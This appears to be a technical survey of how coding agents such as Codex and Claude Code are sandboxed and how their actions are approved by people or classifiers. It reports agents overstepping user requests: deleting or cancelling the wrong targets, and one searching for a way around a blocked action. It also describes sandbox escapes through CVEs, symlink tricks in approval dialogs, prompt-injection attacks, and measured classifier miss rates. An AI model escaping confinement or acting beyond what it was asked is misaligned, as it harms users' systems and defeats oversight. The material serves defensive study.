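On Linux, Codex combines Bubblewrap and seccomp, according to OpenAI. Bubblewrap starts a command with its own view of the file system, in which some folders are read-only or missing, and seccomp filters the system calls the command can make. Codex can also fall back on Landlock, which lets a process give up access to everything except certain paths. Nono, an open-source sandbox for agents, relies on Landlock. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) notes that the limits last for the life of the process, so an agent can't lift them.

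The macOS mechanism is called Seatbelt. Codex writes a profile of permitted operations and starts the command under it with sandbox-exec, a system program on every Mac. Willison (2025), a software developer, calls sandbox-exec "grossly under-documented", so anyone who writes or reviews a profile has little official guidance.

Windows was harder. In Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, an OpenAI engineer explains why three existing mechanisms did not fit:

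- AppContainer isolates applications that know in advance what they need, whereas a coding agent may start any developer tool.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine. It isolates well, but it is separate from the developer's files and tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include it.
- Integrity levels would have required OpenAI to label the project folder as less trusted. Every other less-trusted process on the computer could then have written there too.

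OpenAI's first version gave the sandbox its own identity. Windows allowed a write only if both the developer's account and this identity had permission. This worked well for files, but firewall rules needed administrator rights, which OpenAI wanted to avoid. This version therefore restricted the network by changing settings that common tools read, so that Git and package installers, for example, sent their traffic to a dead address. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory", because a program could ignore the settings and open a connection directly. Even harmless programs with their own networking code would have done so.

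The Windows firewall could not single out the restricted processes while they ran under the developer's account. OpenAI therefore accepted that set-up would need administrator rights, and created two extra user accounts to run commands. The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. The earlier version remains as a fallback with weaker network isolation.

Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* tells Windows users to run Claude Code inside WSL2, a Microsoft feature that provides a real Linux kernel.

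### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a command its own file system and installed programs but uses the host's kernel. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* argues that containers are not a sufficient security boundary, because recent kernel flaws let an ordinary user gain full control of a machine. This objection also applies to bubblewrap and Seatbelt. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so taking over that kernel does not by itself give an attacker control of the host. Micro-VMs are virtual machines that have fewer features and start much faster.

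| | Operating-system sandbox | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Shared with the host | Shared with the host | Its own |
| Files within reach | The developer's own, except where a rule blocks them | Those in the container and any shared folders | Those in the machine and any shared folders |
| Delay | 50 to 164 milliseconds per command | Brief start-up | Hundreds of milliseconds to start a micro-VM, longer for a full one |
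| Set-up | Little on Linux and macOS; administrator rights for the stronger Codex sandbox on Windows | Someone has to install the project's tools in it | The same, plus a share of memory and processor time |
| Compatibility | The developer's existing tools mostly work | Tools that depend on the host may not work | Tools that depend on the host may not work |

Unsloth, a maker of AI software, measured operating-system sandbox delays of 50 milliseconds per call with bubblewrap, 110 with Seatbelt and 164 with MXC, a mechanism in recent versions of Windows 11. These delays add 15 to 49 seconds to a session of 300 commands.

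Compatibility is the main argument against containers and virtual machines on a laptop. OpenAI points out that developers adapt their laptops to their work, that reproducing this environment in a container takes effort, and that some tasks need programs on the host. The micro-VM that Fedora Magazine describes also gets too little memory by default, which can cause the system to kill programs, and it always starts as the administrator.

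Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, describes an intermediate design. The harness runs on the laptop as usual but sends its commands to a separate Linux machine, which can access only the folders the user has shared and has no network access by default. The agent's commands then can't change the harness, and the boundary is easier to audit. Prototypes of this design work with three agents. The set-up for one of them, Pi, switches off the agent's built-in tools, which would otherwise still act on the laptop.

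Isolating the commands doesn't protect everything. Vyskočil and colleagues first assumed that a container would be enough, but then added three more safeguards to their system, Terok. A firewall limits outgoing connections, a separate store keeps credentials away from the agent, and a local copy of the project's repository holds the agent's changes until a person reviews them. In *AI Insight #5*, TNG Technology Consulting tested four sandboxes, including Claude Code's, Nono and two of its own, against six kinds of attack. None blocked everything, but TNG considers each better than no sandbox.

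### What the Codex sandbox allows

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explained the reasons for Codex's default limits. Under the built-in workspace profile, commands can change files in the workspace without approval and can also write to the system's temporary folders.

Some folders in the workspace stay read-only, including those with Git's records and Codex's own settings, because changes to these files could loosen the agent's limits or make Git run code outside the sandbox. Git also stores commits in its folder, so Codex needs approval to make one. Cursor didn't protect Git's folder properly before version 2.5, and Tenable's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records that a manipulated agent could use the folder to escape the sandbox.

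Commands can read nearly everything the developer's account can. Compilers and build tools depend on libraries and configuration files all over the disk, and OpenAI says limiting reads to the workspace would break many ordinary tasks. It acknowledges that files containing API keys may therefore remain readable.

Network access is off partly so that a command that finds a key can't upload it directly. But the harness adds command output to the prompt, so a key that a command prints still reaches the model's provider, and a tool outside the sandbox could send it elsewhere.

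The block also stops the agent from downloading software packages, so many developers will want to relax it. Relaxing it takes care, because in the older settings described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, one switch turns the network on and another applies the list of permitted addresses. If only the first is on, commands have unrestricted network access. OpenAI's staff use Codex with lists of expected and blocked destinations, and an approval request for any unfamiliar address.

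OpenAI says that an agent can still do harm within the default limits. Besides reading secrets, it can insert malicious code into files it is allowed to edit. OpenAI relies on training and alignment to make the model use its access as the user intended.

Strands Box, an open-source sandbox from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, adds rules about how an agent uses its access. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) gives the example of a rule that blocks outgoing web requests after the agent has read a file from a customer-data folder, whichever program it used to read the file. To apply such rules, Strands Box passes the agent's actions through interpreters and other complex code. Marc Brooker of AWS concedes that a bug in this code could let an action bypass the rules. Strands Box can apply rules that an ordinary sandbox can't express, but it gives up some of the small size that Anderson required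 of a reference monitor.

### NVIDIA's controls and the Codex defaults

In January 2026, NVIDIA's red team published three controls that it considers mandatory and six that it recommends. The mandatory ones address the most serious attacks through indirect prompt injection. Codex's default workspace profile comes close to meeting all three but few of the recommended ones:

| NVIDIA's control | Status | Codex by default | Reason for the difference |
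|---|---|---|---|
| Network access only to known-good addresses | Mandatory | No network access | Codex is stricter, which also blocks downloads |
| No writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | The same, except for temporary folders | Many developer tools need temporary files |
| No writes to agent configuration, wherever it is | Mandatory | Git's folder and two agent folders in the workspace are read-only | The list is short, so instruction files and other tools' settings in the workspace may stay writable |
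| No reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Most of the machine is readable | Build tools need files elsewhere |
| A sandbox around the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | A sandbox around commands | Plug-in servers and the browser have separate controls |
| A separate kernel | Recommended | The host's kernel | The developer's existing tools keep working |
| A new approval for every exception | Recommended | One approval can create a lasting rule | Fewer interruptions |
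| Secrets supplied without showing them to the agent | Recommended | Not part of the profile | A profile covers only files and network access |
| Regular clearing of the sandbox | Recommended | Commands work in the developer's lasting environment | The developer wants to keep the files |

The rules on configuration differ more than is clear from the table. NVIDIA wants only the user to change configuration files, by hand, with no option to approve the agent's changes. A Codex user can override the protection of the settings folder with a custom profile.

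The most important difference is in whether commands can read files outside the workspace. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow it, so sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read the standard files where developers keep SSH and cloud credentials. On Windows, OpenAI had to add this access because Codex runs commands under separate accounts, and one Windows user normally can't read another's personal folder. Wiesen explains that the set-up program grants those accounts permission to read the developer's files so that tools work as usual.

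NVIDIA recommends restricting what commands can read but doesn't require it, perhaps because a command that can neither connect to the network nor write outside the workspace can do little with a stolen password. That protection weakens once the developer allows connections to even a few addresses. A reasonable rule is to restrict reading whenever network access is on.

Codex can do this in two ways. The stricter one blocks the whole disk and then restores access to the workspace and a minimal set of system folders. The developer has to add any other folder that the project's tools need. The easier one leaves the disk readable but blocks known locations of secrets. NVIDIA suggests that organisations maintain a list of these locations and prevent users from overriding it. A deny list like this misses a password saved in an unexpected place, but it interferes with less work than the stricter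 method.

Exact paths are safer than patterns in such a list. Before the sandbox starts on Linux and Windows, Codex searches for files that match certain patterns. It may search only to a set depth, so a matching file in a deeper folder could remain readable.

### How confinement fails

A sandbox enforces whatever limits it receives, so the agent must not be able to influence them. NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail* traces Cursor's working-directory flaw, described earlier and fixed in version 3.0, to a tool-call parameter that the agent could set. In that case, the operating system correctly enforced a limit that was wrong.

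According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-50548*, the agent could write wherever the user could, and could replace the program that applied the sandbox, so that later commands ran without it. The attack needed no action from the user beyond a harmless request. In June 2026 the record listed no known exploitation. ilsoftware.it's *Codex evade dalla sandbox e riesce a eseguire comandi sul PC host* reports a similar fault, since repaired, in Codex's file-editing tool, which derived write permission from a path the agent supplied. The folder named in a tool call should never determine what a command may change, though it can safely set where the command starts.

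Components that run outside the sandbox, such as hooks and plug-in servers, are another weakness. In Claude Code, the command that fills the status line also runs outside it. If a user blocks a folder in the sandbox settings, the built-in file-reading tool can still read files there unless a separate permission rule forbids it. Some shell commands also run outside the sandbox, for example when the user approves an unsandboxed retry or, in Codex, when the command matches an allow rule.

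Sometimes the sandbox doesn't start. GitLab, which hosts code and runs automated builds, wraps its agent's jobs in Anthropic's sandbox software. If the build machine lacks the software or the necessary rights, the job by default runs without the sandbox and only logs a warning. Codex doesn't run a command if it can't enforce the chosen limits. GitHub Copilot's local sandbox does the same, according to ilsoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot aggiunge una sandbox locale*. On Linux, however, Copilot can't separately restrict local network access for the programs it starts.

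Finally, a trusted program outside the sandbox may later act on files that the agent wrote inside it, with the developer's full rights.

### Settings for one laptop and one build server

On a laptop, the developer wants to keep using familiar tools and can answer an occasional request. The settings below assume one person working mainly on their own projects.

| Setting on the laptop | Reason |
|---|---|
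| Turn on the sandbox, then try a forbidden write and a forbidden connection | Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and an older sandbox setting in any loaded file can make Codex ignore a new profile |
| Allow writes only in the workspace and a temporary folder | The agent can edit the project without constant requests but can't change the developer's other files |
| Make Git's records, agent settings and instruction files read-only | The agent can't loosen its own limits or leave instructions for later sessions |
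| Allow reads only in the workspace and the folders that the tools need; if this breaks too much, at least block the folders with keys and passwords | A command can't leak what it can't read |
| Repeat the file and network limits in the rules for built-in tools | The sandbox may cover only shell commands |
| Keep the network off, or allow only the addresses that the project needs | GitLab warns that an agent that takes over a permitted service can also use that service's connections |
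| Remove secrets from environment variables and let a proxy outside the sandbox add them to requests | Commands in Claude Code inherit these variables; the proxy must check every destination, as the Docker Sandboxes flaw showed |
| Turn off hooks and plug-in servers that the project doesn't need | In Claude Code, hooks and local plug-in servers run with the developer's full access |
| Open strangers' projects in a virtual machine | A hostile project then has to escape from a separate kernel |

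A build server is better suited to stronger isolation. Its jobs usually start from a prepared set of tools, so a container or virtual machine causes fewer compatibility problems. However, nobody is there to notice a warning or answer a request.

| Setting on the build server | Reason |
|---|---|
| Start a new micro-VM or container for each job and delete it afterwards | Files that one job leaves behind can't affect the next |
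| Stop the job if the sandbox can't start | GitLab added this option in version 19.6; projects that supply their own software image still need a separate check |
| If a container prevents Codex's own sandbox from starting, restrict files and network access in the container | OpenAI recommends this because switching off the inner sandbox leaves the container as the only barrier |
| Download packages first, then disconnect the network before the agent starts | Codex's cloud service works this way by default, so the agent has its packages but no direct way to send data out |
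| Remove secrets before the agent starts | OpenAI warns that a malicious project can send out anything available in a container where Codex has full access |
| Use read-only mode without approval requests for code reviews | The agent has no reason to change files, and nobody can answer |
| Load the sandbox rules only from the project's main branch | GitLab does this, so a proposed change can't loosen the rules for its own review |
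| Send the agent's changes to a separate repository until a person has reviewed them | In Terok, this keeps mistakes and malicious code out of the shared project until someone approves the result |

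## Letting a person or a second model approve actions

Because a sandbox can't tell whether the user wants the result of a command, coding agents refer some actions to an approver, who may be the user or a second model. This protects the user only if four conditions hold:

- The approver sees the action that will really happen.
- The approver understands what it will do.
- The approver pays attention.
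- The decision comes before the action takes effect.

### Dialogs that named the wrong file

*GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in July 2026, describes failures of the first and last conditions in six coding assistants. The assistants wrote to symbolic links, which are file names that redirect to another file, without first working out where the links led. A hostile project could therefore make an assistant change a file elsewhere on the disk, which in the worst case gave the attacker lasting remote access to the developer's machine.

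| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button after the write | Fixed in May |
| Google Antigravity | A dialog that named the link | Fixed in May |
| Cursor | A dialog that named the link | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons after the write | Acknowledged the report in June, no fix announced |
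| Augment | Nothing, for reading or writing | Acknowledged the report in February, no fix announced |
| Claude Code | A dialog that named the link | Rejected the report, but current versions show a warning |

In Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the link and its real target, but the dialog showed only the harmless name. In Windsurf and Amazon Q, even a user who noticed the correct name would have done so too late. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw.

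Anthropic told Wiz that the case fell outside its threat model because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. It had given Mindgard a similar answer about changed configuration files. The argument is weaker in the Wiz case, because the user approved a specific edit and the product made a different one.

Wiz later found that Claude Code 2.1.173 and newer versions follow the link and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. Anthropic replied on 7 July that, after an internal review, it had added this warning in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, for its finding, so the original warning may not have covered this case.

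To fix this, the agent should resolve every link before showing the dialog, clearly mark any write outside the workspace, and write nothing until the user agrees. Anthropic's Claude Code also has a short list of protected files, such as Git's records and the agent's own settings. If a link with an ordinary name leads to one of them, Claude Code now asks the user even in auto mode, where a classifier normally decides.

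### What else an answer can change

An approval can also do more than let one action run. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) describes how the answer to a prompt in Claude Code can add, remove or replace permission rules, or change the permission mode. Such a change can last for the session or be saved in a settings file. For example, the prompt for a shell command may include an option to approve the command and switch the whole session to auto mode.

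Someone or something other than the person at the keyboard can also answer an approval prompt. A hook can answer it, and a marketplace plug-in can include such a hook, so installing a plug-in can add an approver. Anthropic's Remote Control feature lets the user answer from a phone or browser, so anyone who controls the user's claude.ai account can approve commands on the user's machine. Someone who relies on human approval should list these approvers as carefully as the routes, and check which settings each one can change.

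### How much attention people pay

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it published an experiment on attention. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. According to Anthropic, the testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

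The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Testers also became less careful over a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed the same.

Real developers may well refuse more than 13.6% of these commands, because they have more to lose than the testers, who weren't working with their own code or machines. But even at four times that rate, they would stop 54%, far fewer than the classifier. The fall from 17% to 5% during a session is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment at random.

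The design also favoured the classifier because the commands were clearly dangerous, which made them easy for a capable model to recognise. The comparison also didn't count false alarms, so an approver that refused everything would have scored 100%. Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

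Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention, since most prompts concern harmless commands and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI reports that its automatic reviewer for Codex, which can't get bored, approves about 99% of the requests it sees.

In a third comparison, based on real use, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each session from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Grades ran from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

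These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions for more trivial reasons, the share of them involving serious harm would look smaller. Users also chose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

The experiment is the best evidence of the three, because both approvers judged the same commands. It suggests that a tired person is bad at catching dangerous commands, but it doesn't show how well someone would do if they saw only two prompts a day and expected both to matter.

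Without auto mode, many users still wouldn't have reviewed actions carefully. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic describes a fixed order of decisions for each action in auto mode:

1. The user's deny, ask and narrow allow rules apply first.
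2. Reading files and editing files in the workspace need no review. Writes to protected files are an exception, and the first read outside the workspace prompts the user.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and the tasks that the agent gives to sub-agents.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and tool output because hostile text enters a session through it. A separate scanner checks tool output for signs of prompt injection and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads the output.

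The drawback is that the classifier lacks facts about the environment. If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job or invented its name. Anthropic has since restored a few facts from sources it controls. For instance, before a command that could discard work, Claude Code runs its own check for unsaved changes and gives the classifier the result.

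In Anthropic's original design, the decision had two stages. A fast first stage answered only yes or no and leaned towards blocking. If it objected, the same model looked again and reasoned about the case before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
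| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms, but it let through more than twice as many harmful actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history.

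Anthropic's written rules divide the classifier's prohibitions into hard ones, which no message from the user can lift, and soft ones, which the user can lift only by describing the exact action. Sending secrets or private code to an outside service is a hard prohibition by default. But a model interprets these rules, and Sharma and colleagues found that it allowed every call they presented when the instruction came from the user's own input.

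The user can also state a limit, such as "don't push", and the classifier then blocks matching actions until the user lifts it. Unlike a deny rule, this limit can disappear during compaction, because the classifier finds it by rereading the conversation.

### When control returns to the user

After the classifier blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user for approval again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the next action. If the classifier gives no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

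In a headless run, there is usually nobody to ask for approval. Anthropic originally ended the run at these thresholds, but according to its current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also lets an agent keep looking for a way around a block, as one did in Dhuri's study. A team that wants such a run to stop has to add its own limit.

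Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how Codex uses a separate agent, instead of the user, to review requests to go beyond the sandbox. Most commands run inside the sandbox without review. Sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the change "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same until the reviewer approves an exception. The reviewer makes far fewer decisions than Claude Code's classifier, but it never reviews actions that do their damage inside the workspace.

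### Tests against prompt injection

Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test auto mode with 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection that Anthropic had not seen. The testers ran each scenario 10 times, making 720 attempts per model. The results, as Anthropic reports them:

| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% for each |
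| Anthropic's latest models with permission prompts off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The second row shows that the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without any classifier. If the average covers the same three models, 0.09% is about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The test therefore provides good evidence about the models but little about the classifier. Auto-review had many more attacks to stop, and attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded less than a third as often with it as without it.

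The 720 attacks also aren't independent, because they repeat the same 72 scenarios. If each scenario counts once, zero successes in 72 is compatible with a true success rate of about 4%. The attacks were tuned on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the newer models or to auto mode.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger did adapt, and soon had more success. On 26 August he published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version succeeded in three of five runs, and two other versions in three of five and four of five. The samples are tiny, but even one success shows that the true rate isn't zero.

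The 72 scenarios may not have covered this kind of fault. The agent ran code that looked harmless, and files it had just downloaded changed what the code did. Willison (2026) reports a reader's correction that this isn't classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a hostile instruction. In a few runs the agent detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger recommends a sandbox with restricted network access, which limits the damage if the approver is wrong.

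### Why one study found that auto mode missed 81%

To test for ordinary mistakes, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that were clear in purpose but often vague about the target. The tests, run in spring 2026 and reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, asked the agent to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel an old job for one ticket when jobs with similar names belonged to someone else. Each request had a fixed list of targets the agent was allowed to touch.

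The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected a target outside the list, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, or 81.0%:

| Actions | Outside the user's request | Allowed anyway | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 permitted actions it reviewed (31.9%). The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% without permission checks, a gain of about four tasks.

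Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from the 93 edits. Auto mode doesn't review edits in the workspace because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. But in the experiment, a file in the workspace also represented the state of outside systems. When the agent couldn't find the program for deleting stored files, it often deleted their entries from this file instead, and Ji and colleagues counted that as a deletion.

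With a real storage service, changing a local list would usually not affect the stored files. But many teams keep files in their projects that control servers or data pipelines, and editing one can have serious effects once another program acts on the change. The 100% figure therefore reflects a real gap for those teams, while the 81.0% figure probably overstates the problem for an ordinary software project.

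The 70.3% is the fairer measure of the classifier, and it is still four times Anthropic's figure. One reason is that people had already recognised the 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's sample as wrong, when an employee refused them or someone flagged them later. Ji and colleagues instead placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and the two might differ only in the owner's name.

Judging those cases also requires facts that auto mode doesn't give its classifier. The command contains the name of a job, but the list showing who owns the job is tool output, which the classifier doesn't receive. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier instead relies on signs that an action is sweeping. It missed 94.4% of excessive actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request named a broad range, though the mix of tasks explains part of this difference.

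Without the storage tasks, which caused 78 of the 115 misses, the overall miss rate falls to 64%, which is still high for work that many developers delegate. The study tested one model, Sonnet 4.6, ran each request once and had Claude Opus label the actions. A person who rechecked 50 labels agreed with 44. Anthropic has since changed the default classifier model and given it more context, partly in response to attacks from Apollo Research, so a new run might give a different result.

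Auto mode's published miss rates vary with the type of action. It missed 11% of blatant commands, 17% of mistakes that people had noticed and 70% of plausible actions on the wrong target. A developer can judge which figure applies by checking whether the danger is visible in the command itself.

### Judging the effects instead of the command

A command's effect often isn't visible in its text. Two projects may use the same command to clean up and rebuild the program, but in one of them the clean-up step deletes the source code. Neither a person nor a classifier can tell the projects apart by reading the command, so neither meets the second condition, that the approver understands the action.

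Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a system called CAPER that runs the command before deciding:

1. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off, records the system calls and holds back the output.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections and secrets that the command read.
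4. A model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the result and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues compared it with auto mode and other approvers on two sets of tasks. SABER contains 682 development tasks that involve various dangers. YoloFS-Ext contains 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, plus a harmless version of each.

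| | No approval | Auto mode | CAPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABER tasks that ended in harm | 19.7% | 14.8% | 6.7% |
| YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | 71.6% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| Harmless twins wrongly blocked | Not applicable | 3.9% | 1.0% |

This test of auto mode used GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. That differs from the product Anthropic's customers use, so the figures can't show how often Claude would cause harm. Wu and colleagues also ran CAPER inside Claude Code with the same two models, which allows a comparison of the methods. With CAPER, harm fell to 10.0% on SABER and 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext.

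A further test measured how much the report helps. Without it, CAPER's own approver let 17.6% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, because it had no way to tell the two apart. With the report, it made far fewer mistakes of both kinds. When a model instead predicted the effects by reading the files, fewer tasks ended in harm, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

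YoloFS shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it undo them, but 35.3% of the same tasks still ended in harm. In 36 of the 102 runs the agent never undid anything, and 33 of those runs ended in harm. Letting the user or the agent undo changes is a poor substitute for deciding beforehand whether to allow them.

CAPER has its own weaknesses. Restoring a snapshot can't undo a message that has left the machine, so the trial run needs to be cut off from outside services, and a command that depends on them may fail or behave differently. A malicious program might detect the trial and wait until the real run to do harm. The approver also reads tool output, which auto mode's classifier does not, and an attacker could try to influence it there. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who knew about CAPER. CAPER also blocked some useful work. On SABER, the agent safely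 completed 48.6% of tasks with it and 57.4% without any approval. The typical decision took 3.2 seconds.

### Which decisions to leave to a person

Human approval is most useful when the user has information that no model has, such as which of two similar databases still matters. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In auto mode, an ask rule sends such an action to the user for approval. But the rule matches the text of a command, and Anthropic warns that a rule for Git pushes misses commands with certain options before `push`. A hook that inspects the whole command is more thorough.

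These prompts should be rare, because the testers had mostly stopped paying attention after 50 of them. The sandbox and deny rules should handle every action they can. Each remaining prompt should show the resolved path or exact target, and its owner if the harness can determine it.

People seem more willing to object to a plan than to a command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and only 3% of permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern software design rather than safety, but they show that users read the plan. A user who approves a plan still hasn't checked the commands that follow. In Claude Code, one way to accept a plan also starts auto mode, in which the classifier determines whether each command stays within the plan.

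## Working out what the layers are worth together

A classifier that misses one dangerous command in ten may be good enough if another layer stops most of the commands it misses. That depends on how often both layers miss the same commands, which their separate miss rates don't show.

### When miss rates multiply

For two layers A and B that check the same harmful actions,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed).

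If the layers fail independently, the second factor is B's ordinary miss rate, so two layers that each miss 10% together miss 1%. If B fails on exactly the same actions as A, together they still miss 10%, and the second layer adds no protection.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers allows a check on real data, because a person and the classifier judged the same dangerous commands. Anthropic published five of the numbers below (1,053, 937, 800, 143 and 6), and the others follow by subtraction:

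| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands. If their failures had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused the same share of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 16. They refused 6 (5.2%), so the commands that got past the classifier were evidently harder for people to catch too.

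Together, the two layers block 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone blocks 89.0%, so adding a person gains 0.6 percentage points. If the two layers worked independently, the pair would be expected to block 90.5%, a gain of 1.5 points.

If the failures were independent, so few refusals would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. But that calculation assumes every command was a separate case, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If many testers saw the same few commands, a single one that both approvers wrongly allowed could account for much of the overlap.

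The 89.6% also applies to an arrangement that nobody tested. The testers and the classifier made their decisions separately, and in auto mode the classifier replaces most prompts instead of adding to them. A user who still had to answer every prompt might check commands less carefully, knowing that a classifier had already approved them.

The overlap could be much smaller for other kinds of mistake. The commands in this experiment were clearly dangerous, so the testers needed no special knowledge to recognise them. But when an agent is about to cancel one of two similarly named jobs, the user may know who owns each, while the classifier does not. The experiment is good evidence that asking a busy person to repeat the classifier's check adds little, but it did not test questions that only the user can answer.

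A joint miss rate measured on ordinary mistakes can't be assumed to hold for attackers, who look for actions that both layers miss. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attacks optimised separately against a model and its guard got past both together.

### Actions that only one layer checks

Multiplication also requires both layers to check the action. Trębacz and colleagues use a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI to illustrate how Codex divides the work. Of these, 9,280 ran in the sandbox without review. The other 720 needed to leave the sandbox and went to the automatic reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

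The reviewer can't catch a harmful edit among the 9,280, and the sandbox can't contain a harmful command among the 713. For most purposes, then, each action has one layer of protection, even though the product has two. Trębacz and colleagues note that the proportions vary with the task and the sandbox settings.

If a share *s* of harmful actions reaches a layer, and the layer misses a share *m* of those, its overall miss rate is 1 − *s*(1 − *m*). In Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode, 91 of the 142 excessive actions reached the classifier, which missed 70.3% of them. The formula gives 1 − 0.641 × 0.297, or 81%, the overall rate they reported. Even a perfect classifier would have missed 36%, because the other 51 actions were file edits that never reached it.

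### When approval switches off the sandbox

One layer can also disable another. In November 2026, Li found that allow rules can disable the read-only sandbox in Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex. By itself, the sandbox had prevented lasting file changes in all 55 of Li's cases, in which inspection programs write files or start other programs. Li then considered the same sandbox setting with allow rules for the inspection programs. The rules matched 39 of the 55 commands, which left those 39 unprotected because Codex runs matching commands without the sandbox.

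Li derived the 39 from the gate's decisions and tested for the forbidden effect in ten live trials with two models. It occurred in all ten, and the sandbox didn't start in any of them.

The sandbox was missing for exactly the commands that the gate had wrongly approved, so multiplying the two layers' separate miss rates would have been badly misleading here. The gate let through 71% of the commands and the sandbox let through no lasting changes, which would give a combined miss rate of zero.

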